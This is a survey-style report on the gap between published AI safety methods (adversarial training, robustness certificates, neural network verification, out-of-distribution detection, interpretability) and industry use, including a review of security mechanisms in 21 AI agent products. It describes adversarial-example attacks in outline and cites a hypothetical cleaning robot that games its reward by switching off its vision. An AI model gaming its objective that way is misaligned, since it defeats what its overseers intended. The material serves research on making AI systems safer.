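# Why companies leave academic AI safety methods unused, and why verification tools lag behind

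## The safety methods in question and the steps from paper to product

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Most are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the units' numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. Learned systems recognise pedestrians for driver-assistance software, mark suspicious areas on medical scans and write text. They can fail in ways that hand-written software does not, and since the mid-2010s researchers at universities and companies have published many techniques to address those failures.

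A safety method is a published technique meant to prevent, detect or bound harmful behaviour of a learned system. Adoption means that a company uses the method in a product, or in the process that decides whether the product ships. A company's own research papers do not count as adoption. By this definition, companies seem to have adopted few of the methods. In *When to Trust AI*, a 2023 survey of mathematical guarantees for neural networks, Kwiatkowska and Zhang judged that the tools still needed considerable scientific and methodological progress before developers would adopt them.

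Much of the research follows the agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It lists five problems, including how a machine can learn by trial and error without doing damage in the process, and how it should behave when its surroundings differ from its training data.

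### Adversarial examples and three responses to them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the usual example, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to people. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a more worrying example, a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one, though they concede that it is arguably artificial.

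*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation of why tiny changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. A unit in a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε times n times the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so shifting each by 0.007 raises the sum by roughly a thousand times the average size of a weight, while the change to the picture is too small to notice. The explanation also led to an attack that needs little computation. The attacker works out which direction of change in each pixel increases the network's error, then shifts every pixel one small step in that direction.

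The property that defenders want is easy to write down. Let f(x) be the class that the network gives to input x, and let ε be the largest change to be tolerated. The network has the robustness property at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The bars stand for a distance, commonly either the largest change to any single pixel or the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two images. The property concerns one input at a time, so each photograph needs its own proof. It also requires only that the label stay the same, so a network that reads a stop sign as a speed limit, and does so for every nearby image, has the property at that sign. Kwiatkowska and Zhang rule this out in their own definition by requiring the true label for every x′.

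Adversarial training is the most direct response. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network the right answers to them. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits and the adversarially trained one 17.9%, although it was still 81.4% confident, on average, in its remaining mistakes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) framed adversarial training as two nested problems in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An inner search looks for the change δ, within the permitted distance, that makes the network's error on x + δ as large as possible. An outer search then adjusts the weights to make that worst error small. They ran the inner search in many small steps instead of one. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on digits under the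 strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. These networks had to be considerably larger than the plain task requires.

Those percentages describe the attacks that the researchers ran. A better attack might do more damage, and several defences of the period did fall to better attacks. A robustness certificate answers this worry: it is a mathematical guarantee that the robustness property holds at a given input, whatever the attacker does within the stated distance. (It has nothing to do with approval by an authority.) Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates by building a new classifier around an existing one. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times over, asks the old network to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If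 the noise has strength σ, the top label turns up with probability at least p, and every other label with probability at most q, then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. For scale, a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by its full range of 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

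On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at radius 0.5, with a classifier that was 67% accurate on untouched images. At radius 3.0, the certified share fell to 12% and accuracy on untouched images to 44%. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training and raised the certified share at radius 0.5 to 56%. The probabilities come from sampling, so the guarantee has a small, adjustable chance of error. It also covers only the noise-averaging classifier, which a company would have to ship in place of its original network.

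Neural network verification checks a network without changing it. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a stated property holds for all inputs in a region, or to find a counterexample. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. The property need not concern robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system on unmanned aircraft, each with 300 units of the kind that makes verification hard. They proved, for instance, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Such a proof covers every input in the region, which no number of test flights could do. The networks were very small, though, and the number of cases a verifier may have to consider can double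 with each added unit of this kind.

### Unfamiliar inputs, trial and error, and opaque reasons

The other three families deal with failures that can occur without an attacker. Detection of unfamiliar inputs, or "out-of-distribution detection", addresses the tendency of networks to answer confidently when they should not answer. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which labeled the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. Their motivating example was a diagnostic system that issues a firm diagnosis for a difficult scan instead of passing it to a doctor.

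Their remedy was simple. Even when a model's stated confidence is too high, it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so they flagged any input whose confidence fell below a threshold. A classifier of small photographs gave a randomly chosen familiar image higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one 96% of the time. For a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and then given blog posts, the figure was 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The method works worst when the new material resembles the old. It was still a hard baseline to beat five years later, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

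Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a product and could injure somebody nearby while experimenting. Reinforcement learning with constraints counts unwanted events, such as collisions, separately from the reward, and looks for the behaviour with the highest reward among those that keep the average count under a limit. If the limit is one collision per hundred runs, an arm that hits a worker once in two hundred runs satisfies it. Achiam and colleagues promised that their method would stay near the limits throughout training, with any overshoot bounded, and tested it on simulated walking robots. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) were still trying to fix instability near the limits in *Incentivizing Safer Actions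 in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

Interpretability methods show people what a network bases its answers on. The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of each picture had driven the answer, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a planted fault. The experiment did not address the harder question of whether an explanation would expose a fault that nobody planted,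 in a much larger network.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, two words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation means checking whether the specification, and the system built to it, serve the actual need in real conditions.

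An imaginary pedestrian detector for a car has to meet two requirements. It must find 99.9% of adults who are standing or walking, in daylight, at up to 50 metres, and it must give the same answer when any pixel changes by up to two brightness levels. The supplier tests the first requirement on a large set of images and proves the second, image by image, with a sound verifier. The detector passes, and the carmaker sells the car in a city where people cross at dusk, in wheelchairs, pushing bicycles or bending over. The detector misses some of them. A stronger verifier would not have helped, because the verification was correct and the requirements did not cover these cases.

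Amodei and colleagues described the same problem for systems that learn from a reward. Their fictional cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it meets its objective perfectly by switching off its own vision. The aircraft proofs also depend on validation. Katz and colleagues could prove what a network does when an intruder is beyond a given distance, but someone who knows aircraft has to judge whether that distance is right. Of the six families, adversarial training, certificates, verifiers and constrained learning take the requirement as given. Interpretability and the detection of unfamiliar inputs can at least provide hints that the requirement, or the data behind it, left something out.

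### What a method must get through

Between a published method and a product that uses it lie five steps.

1. The method addresses a failure the company has. A maker of car cameras may lose far more sleep over glare and rain than over an opponent who edits pixels.
2. It works on the company's model. Size is one obstacle and access another. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, notes that research often assumes a model open to inspection, while operators frequently depend on components that a vendor controls.
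3. It costs an acceptable amount, in money, engineers' time, computing and lost accuracy.
4. It yields evidence that someone accepts. That someone may be a regulator, a customer or the company's own release committee.
5. It keeps up as the model changes. A proof covers one fixed set of weights, so the company has to repeat it after retraining. When a model fails the check, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out, it is often unclear how to repair it short of an expensive new training run.

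A method can stall at any step between paper and product, and doing well at one step doesn't help it through the next. Randomized smoothing, for example, works on networks of any design and size, a requirement that stopped other certification methods. But the company must then run the network many times for each answer and give up some accuracy. Even a method that meets every technical requirement can produce a number that no approving body knows how to interpret.

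Outsiders see little of this process. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that companies have little reason to publish their defences, so they may be using methods that don't appear in the public record. Any estimate of the gap between research and use is therefore uncertain and probably too high.

### Four explanations and a dissent

People who accept that the gap is real disagree about its cause. One explanation is that research aims at the wrong targets. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives an example from software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer. It reports that 15 of 21 commercial systems ask a person to approve actions. Five recent academic papers studied a technique for replacing that human judgement, but none of the systems uses it. If this explanation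 is right, most methods should stop at the first step, and making them faster or cheaper would change little.

Another explanation is that companies lack the incentive to use these methods. On this account the methods would work well enough, but nobody pays a company for using them or penalises it for leaving them out, so even a modest cost is too much. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 72 people in which functionality took priority over security. If this explanation is right, adoption would rise after a lawsuit or a new legal duty, even with no change in the technology.

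The third possible explanation is that the tools are too weak. They handle small networks and simple properties, while products contain large networks with requirements that are hard to state. A company could therefore have good reason to adopt the tools and still be unable to. The last explanation is that standards are missing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that established software safety engineering relies on a control structure that people programmed explicitly. A trained network has no such structure, so an assessor whose rules assume readable code may have no procedure for accepting a robustness certificate, even if the mathematics is sound.

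These explanations can all be true at once, in different industries or for different methods. They also overlap, since a missing standard weakens the incentive to pay for a tool.

The dissenting view is that there is little to explain, because universities explore many ideas, companies adopt the few that prove useful, and adoption is slow in most fields. Formal verification of conventional software and hardware was also once an academic pursuit, and industry now uses tools for it. Verification of neural networks became practical for even small networks only around 2017. If delay is the main cause, the oldest methods should be the most widely used by now, and use should be growing without any change in the law or in what journals reward. If adversarial training, which dates from 2014, is used as little as a technique from 2022, time alone is a poor explanation.

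## How much academic safety work companies use

There seems to be no public count of products that use adversarial training, robustness certificates or detectors for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have instead interviewed practitioners, sent out questionnaires and read product documentation. Most studied security, meaning protection against deliberate attacks on machine learning systems, and few studied failures that occur without an attacker. Their results suggest that companies make little use of academic methods, but the evidence is limited, and some of it measures something other than use.

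### Early surveys of machine learning security

Later studies often start from figures that a team at Microsoft collected. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though in a small organisation one person could hold both roles. They chose organisations with fairly mature investments in machine learning. Most worked in fields such as finance, health care, cybersecurity and government, where one would expect more care about security than average.

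All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. When the interviewers asked whether they secured those systems, three said yes, 22 said no, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. Five of the 28 claimed working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. The paper's introduction puts the number without the right tools at 25, which seems to count the three missing answers as noes.

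These organisations did not neglect security in general, but they had not extended routine security checks to their models. All of them knew the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine of checks for ordinary software that Microsoft developed after a worm hit its servers in 2001, and that 122 organisations followed in some form by 2020. Availability was not the obstacle, at least for testing models against adversarial examples. Free software for this already existed, and the security guidance for TensorFlow, a popular framework for building models, linked to it.

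The interviewers also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Only two chose adversarial examples, the attack that adversarial training and robustness certificates address, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. However, none of the organisations had products like cars or drones, and a carmaker might well have answered differently.

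Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed a larger and more varied group. Their 139 respondents worked for organisations in at least 26 countries, and the largest fields were health care and IT security. One of the 32 questions was about which security measures the respondent's organisation had in place for its AI systems. The options were documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response, security testing, "none" and "other".

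This list makes the survey hard to use as a measure of academic influence. A company that trained its models on adversarial examples would presumably have ticked "mitigations", but so might a company that had only restricted access to its data. The paper also reports how many measures respondents had, but not how common each measure was. The 40 people who reported knowledge of attacks on machine learning had 3.45 measures on average, and the other 99 had 2.72. The main text gives p = 0.0024 for this difference and the appendix gives p = 0.05, so its statistical significance is best treated as borderline.

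In free-text answers, a few respondents called an attack irrelevant to them because they already had a defence. One listed multifactor login, access controls, logging, monitoring and encryption as defences against adversarial examples. Another, asked about poisoning, said that the company used very little public data for training. These are sensible precautions, but a competent security team could have arrived at them without reading any papers on adversarial machine learning.

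Grosse and colleagues also found that organisations tended to have more measures if they had already had an AI system circumvented, expected an attack in the next 12 months, or had had models in production for longer. The size of the organisation made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that companies act once a threat feels real to them, although a survey at one point in time cannot show whether the sense of threat came before the measures.

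Only 24 of the 139 respondents said that somebody had got round one of their AI systems. When the researchers asked for a description of the worst case, just five replies described something recognisable as an attack on machine learning. In one, employees of a partner company who were labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. Two others concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused those on purpose.

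The researchers recruited part of the sample through an online community around a toolkit for defending models, which would tend to raise the number of measures reported. The respondents also included 35 academics without industry experience, whose effect on the results is hard to guess. Both surveys are dated, since they describe practice before large language models became ordinary commercial products.

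### A newer survey with 12 professionals

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* came out in 2026, but the researchers recruited some of the professionals at a conference in March 2023, so its data are older than the publication date suggests. Twelve people from industry filled in a ten-minute questionnaire. To represent academia, the researchers had 15 students, most of them studying for a master's degree, try two security puzzles and answer questions about them. Students' opinions of puzzles are poor evidence of what universities publish, and the researchers asked neither group which defences anyone used.

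They tested five hypotheses on the professionals:

- Concern about attacks depends on a person's background. They report that this held for work experience and education in security and for education in privacy, but not for a background in machine learning.
- Professionals learn about attacks through capture-the-flag contests, games in which players break into deliberately weak systems. They found no support for this, as nobody mentioned the contests.
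- Company policies deal properly with attacks on machine learning. They found no support for this either.
- Non-technical factors such as ethics and money matter for adopting defences. The answers were consistent with this.
- Technical factors such as accuracy and speed matter for adopting defences. The answers were consistent with this too.

The result on background is not statistically significant once the arithmetic is corrected. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples. It adds up the probabilities, under pure chance, of the observed table of answers and of every other table that is no more likely. The researchers reported only the probability of the observed table, and for privacy education they printed 0.001 where their own formula gives 0.18. The full test on their tables gives about 0.80 for security work experience, 0.07 for security education and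 0.73 for privacy education, all above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

Five of the 12 professionals had come across a security vulnerability in a machine learning project. Seven said they kept up with threats to machine learning, and their favourite sources were social media platforms such as LinkedIn and X. One mentioned reading the proceedings of a research conference. A sample this small proves little, but it suggests that few practitioners may learn about threats directly from research papers.

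### Security mechanisms in 21 agent products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, published in May 2026, comes closest to measuring how much academic safety work companies use. Three researchers at UCLA reviewed the public documentation of 21 software agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus, as it stood in April 2026. They also collected 59 academic papers and sorted the security mechanisms in both into five categories.

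In scope configuration, a person sets which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. With runtime approval, the agent stops and asks before it acts. Policy specification means writing rules about what the agent may do. With trust labelling, a person marks data sources or tools as more or less trustworthy, and the system carries those labels along as the agent works and uses them to allow or refuse actions. Intent anchoring requires nothing extra from the user, because the system automatically checks the agent's actions against the original request.

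| Mechanism | Academic papers | Products (of 21) | Share of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | 4 | 16 | 76% |
| Runtime approval | 5 | 15 | 71% |
| Policy specification | 13 | 14 | 67% |
| Trust labelling | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Intent anchoring | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The researchers also examined 26 security add-ons for agents and found the same split. Eight offered policy specification, six offered scope configuration and four offered runtime approval. None offered trust labelling or intent anchoring.

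The paper's headline claim is that the categories academics study most, intent anchoring and trust labelling, have no deployments. Its table shows no deployments for either category, but it doesn't show that they are the most studied. Policy specification has the most papers, 13, and about two thirds of the products have it. The paper's appendix also calls it the category with the most academic work. Intent anchoring has five papers, the same number as runtime approval, which 15 products use. Trust labelling, with eight papers, is the only category that fits the claim reasonably well. Across the table's five categories, the number of papers and the number of products are almost unrelated (the correlation is about 0.05), though five points are too few to conclude much from.

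An earlier survey by the same three researchers and several colleagues supports the headline better. Of the 41 defences for agents it covered, fifteen relied on a language model to judge whether an action served the user's intent, and nine or ten relied on a person. This suggests that academics lean towards automation. The newer collection of papers is badly suited to confirming it, because the researchers left out defences that involve no human, which are the most automated ones.

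The table also appears to count some products with policy specification more than once, listing 14 sets of rules in 11 products as 14 products. For instance, the detailed listing in the appendix gives Claude Code three entries and Cursor two, since each has several separate ways to write rules. Counting each product once lowers the share from 67% to 52%, which is still far above the two empty rows.

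The kinds of policy specification that academics propose differ from those that companies ship. In four of the 14 product entries, ordinary users write the rules in everyday language, which none of the 13 papers proposes. Five entries rely on the agent's own language model to read and follow the rules, which no paper proposes either. Roughly half the papers have a separate program enforce the rules, as do several products. Seven papers and three products allow rules as specific as a single parameter of a single action. In four papers, a language model drafts the rules and a person then reviews them, which no product does.

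Companies may agree with academics on the general topic without using their research. Companies favour rules that are quick to write, while academics put more of their effort into rules that are precise or that adapt to the task. Even the high figures at the top of the table are weak evidence of academic influence, because ordinary computer security has long used lists of permitted files and requests for permission. A company that limits an agent to one folder may not have drawn on any of the four papers on scope configuration.

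### Responsible AI, where use has grown

Adoption looks better in the wider field that companies call responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, explainability and privacy as well as security and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies that appeared between 2019 and August 2025 and drew on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar work with people in industry. The review concludes that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, and that companies have made the work more professional and routine and increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines, documentation and policies.

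They also found problems that have lasted through the whole period. Practitioners often lack training and support from their organisations. The tools and guidelines they receive tend to be general and fit poorly with a particular product, industry or way of developing models. Companies have begun to consult outsiders such as end users and experts in the field, but with a good deal of friction.

This review is probably the best evidence that the gap between research and practice has narrowed in places. It doesn't show what share of companies uses a given toolkit, because the reviewers grouped findings into themes from studies that had put different questions to different people. The number of studies per year also rose from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024, so some of the apparent growth in use may come from researchers studying it more.

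Nearly all of the evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 of the studies with 27 participants on average. Three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work, and two used controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

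The guidelines and documentation that companies have taken up change what a team discusses and writes down before a release. This can prevent harm, but it doesn't prove how a network will behave. Software toolkits are closer to academic methods because they usually package published techniques, such as measures of fairness or ways to explain a prediction, in a form that a team can run. Interpretability therefore seems the most likely of the technical families to have gained from this growth. The review gives no comparable reason to think that robustness certificates or neural network verifiers have.

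### How far the numbers can be trusted

Both samples are small enough for chance alone to matter. If the 25 organisations that answered Siva Kumar and colleagues had been a random sample, three yes answers would be compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 31%. Zero out of 21 agent products would likewise be compatible with a rate of up to 16%. Neither sample was random, so the real uncertainty is wider than these ranges.

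Practitioners may also give a wrong answer in good faith. Ten of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. If the provider did so, the organisation had a defence but might still have answered no. Many of the security analysts assumed that the algorithms in common frameworks were already hardened against attack, so some could have answered yes with no defence in place. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much protection counted as "secure".

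Counting from product documentation avoids relying on faulty memories and beliefs, but the UCLA researchers acknowledge that the 21 products may contain mechanisms that no public document mentions. This matters most for intent anchoring, which users don't see, so companies have little need to explain it in a manual. The researchers also counted only mechanisms that involve a person. Salesforce, a maker of business software, labels data inside its agent platform, but users never see the labels, so the product was not counted as having trust labelling. Under a looser definition, at least one of the two counts of zero would have been one.

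The hardest problem is deciding what counts as using a method. A company can take the central idea from a paper and build something simpler that shares no code or mathematics with the original. For example, the RTBAS paper on runtime approval describes an agent that estimates the risk of each action and asks the user only about the dangerous ones. According to the UCLA survey, no product has adopted this design, but its appendix notes that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also asks only when it estimates that the risk is high. Similarly, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks permission to go outside it.

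The method has no users on a strict count and at least two on a loose one. The strict count is easier to apply consistently, but it will miss a good deal of influence. The loose count may overstate the method's influence, since engineers at both companies could have thought of asking less often without any help from a paper. The survey relied on public documents, and settling the question would take interviews with the engineers who built the products.

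## What academic publishing rewards, and what that leaves out

Companies may use few academic safety methods because researchers develop the methods to get papers accepted, and reviewers accept papers without asking who would use the results. Reviewers look for a new idea and evidence that it beats the old ones. The most convenient evidence is a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed test that other researchers have already used. In research on adversarial examples, the benchmark also has to specify what the attacker may do, because scores against different attackers aren't comparable. An author who picks a new test or a more realistic attacker can't compare results with earlier papers, so most authors keep the old test and attacker. The field then gets steadily better at the test, whether or not the test resembles a problem that any company has.

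RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers under attack, shows how such a choice can perpetuate itself. Its organisers began with two kinds of pixel change because these were "the most studied settings in the literature", and the leaderboard then gave later authors a reason to study the same two. This doesn't prove that reviewers are to blame, since the leaderboard doesn't record the papers they rejected. Authors might also keep to a familiar test because the code is ready to use.

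Before most of the safety literature was written, Kiri Wagstaff argued in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) that the field had lost touch with problems of importance to science and society. She wrote that researchers relied on standard datasets and abstract scores, and seldom took their results back to the people who had the original problem. In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (2024), Rolnick and colleagues similarly argued that the field undervalues research that starts from a particular real-world problem, and that its habits in reviewing, hiring and teaching hold such work back, even though it can also produce new methods. The two papers are 12 years apart, which suggests that the incentives changed little in between.

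### Small photographs and tiny changes

The most popular test of robustness uses CIFAR-10, the set of colour photographs on which Mądry and colleagues tried adversarial training. Its 10,000 test photographs show ten kinds of thing, such as horses, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may change each number by up to 8, a limit written as ε = 8/255. A standard suite called AutoAttack then runs four attacks on each photograph. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that the network still labels correctly afterwards.

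*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the network that led the list in April 2026. The figures below come from RobustBench, except the one for the best ordinary classifier, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from a separate leaderboard.

| Network | Correct on untouched photographs | Correct under attack |
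|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 99.50% | not given |
| Ordinary network on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An increase from 44% to 74% is progress on the test, but much of it came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million artificial photographs, compared with 50,000 in the original training set. Some steps were also very small. In 2023, a change to the network design raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%, a gain of 38 photographs out of 10,000.

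Differences of this size depend on how carefully researchers run the attacks. The MeanSparse method scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a more suitable attack lowers its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. Bunzel still describes it as the most robust model and uses the higher number. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results on only a quarter of the test photographs because the attacks need so much computing. Its scores were about half a point above the official ones, a bigger difference than the improvement that set the 2023 record.

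The list has also stopped changing. Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks the same network first. People may have stopped submitting entries, so a better network could exist elsewhere. But the lack of change also fits a prediction by Bartoldson and colleagues that progress would come to require a great deal of computation. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results and found that robust accuracy should level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with current techniques would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

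They also ran a small study in which people classified about 90% of the attacked photographs correctly. The attack had changed some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. The benchmark still counts that label as correct, so a network that agreed with human viewers would be marked wrong. If the estimate holds up, the last ten points of the scale reflect this fault in the benchmark.

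Papers on robust networks rarely show how much ordinary accuracy is lost in making them robust. A company would want to know this before anything else, since wrong answers drive customers away. Bunzel compared all 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 list with the best ordinary classifier and found them 12 points less accurate on average. Some of that gap exists because robust networks often use older designs. The average gap was 7.6 points when he compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design, though for more than half of them he had to substitute a related design. The leading robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes on untouched photographs as the best ordinary classifier.

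Bunzel doesn't think anyone hides the figure on purpose. Authors write for other robustness researchers, who compare a new robust network with the previous one. Robust networks also use different designs from the ones that top the ordinary leaderboards, and some train on extra data, so a fair comparison isn't obvious. RobustBench lists an ordinary network in last place, but comparing the leader with that network understates the loss of accuracy, which appears to be only about one point.

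The score leaves out most of the ways a camera system fails. It doesn't cover blur, noise and similar damage, which RobustBench has on a separate list, where the best score was 92.78% in August 2025. The methods at the top of that list are not among the 98 on the other list, so a buyer can't look up a network that does well on both. The score also doesn't cover unfamiliar objects, stickers on a road sign, tampering with the training data or mistakes in the software around the network.

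### Attackers in practice

Security researchers objected early to the assumption that an attacker can change every pixel of a picture, but only slightly. This limit makes sense if the attacker needs a picture that nobody can distinguish from the original. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined the situations that papers used to justify studying such attacks and found that most did not fit this condition. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) summarises their conclusions by saying that no realistic situation required an invisible change, and that in many the attacker had simpler options. For instance, somebody who wants to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter can crop it, tint it or put a border around it. The change can be obvious because the filter's operator never sees the original.

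Evtimov and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and the University of Washington, reached a similar view from experience with full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. They found that the standard assumption, that attackers make small edits to the numbers that reach the model, is wrong for two reasons. Most relevant attackers can't edit those numbers, because they can only put things in front of a camera. Attackers who can edit them have no reason to stop at small changes and could replace the whole image.

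Many of the weaknesses they found were outside the networks, in ordinary code that combined several models' answers, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. They also found that even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so a defender could have the system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. On video, an object built to fool the network did so in only some frames, and a defender could treat this flicker as a warning.

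Neither of these defences would raise a network's robust accuracy, so a researcher who proposed one would have no improved score to show reviewers, even though a company might find it cheap and useful. This is the best argument that the benchmark misdirects effort, but it comes from one team's account of its own employer's systems.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection in its title. The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues depends on calculating a gradient, as do most attacks in academic papers. Apruzzese and colleagues used real cases to argue that people who get past machine learning systems tend to use simple tricks instead. The organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed seem to have agreed, since few of them saw adversarial examples as their worst threat.

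Many published defences failed when other researchers tested them, even against the kind of attacker they were designed to stop. Several from well-known conferences now score close to zero on RobustBench. A buyer who can't tell in advance which defences will last has good reason to be wary of all of them.

### The same gaps in company research

Company researchers have much less need to please reviewers, and their employers have products and users. If academic rewards were the main cause of the problem, companies' own research should pay more attention to systems in use than academic research does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

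To find the papers on safety and reliability, the researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "robustness" and "testing", which removed about half. A language model then checked whether each remaining paper was about either subject. This left 1,178 papers, or one in eight, of which 795 were academic and 383 corporate. The model sorted these into eight categories, including alignment (making a model behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, and risks after deployment. It worked only from titles and abstracts, so it could miss a deployment that a paper mentioned only in its main text. The study names the model in three different ways, which would make the sorting hard to repeat.

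Few papers dealt with systems in use. Two language models estimated that between 15% and 35% of testing and evaluation papers discussed deployment substantially, with little difference between companies and universities. Only four papers in the whole collection covered moderation and filtering, the checks a company places around a model to catch harmful requests and answers.

The paper's best-known figures are that 4% of corporate and 6% of academic papers deal with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These figures need more care because they are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the 1,178 on safety. They also come from a keyword search, in which an experiment on old financial news counts because it mentions finance, while a study of a chatbot with millions of users may not count. The percentages therefore measure interest in certain subjects,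 and only indirectly the amount of research on deployed systems.

Subject to that caution, companies paid even less attention to most of these subjects than universities did. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, and by that count universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published eight. Universities published a little over twice as much overall, which explains only part of the difference. The exception was factual and coding errors, on which universities published 28 papers and companies 24. Relative to their total output, companies studied these errors about twice as often as universities did, perhaps because customers notice them and complain.

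Academic publishing therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for generative AI. Strauss and colleagues think that companies avoid publishing evidence of harm because it could hurt sales or help someone sue them. They also blame a school of thought that focuses more on dangers inside the model than on how people use it. Companies also keep the records of what users ask and what goes wrong, so an academic who wanted to study a deployed system might have no data, even if reviewers would welcome the paper.

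The companies may also do more of this work than they publish. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, and no collection of papers could include private monitoring. Their evidence covers public research, which a smaller company without its own safety team would have to rely on.

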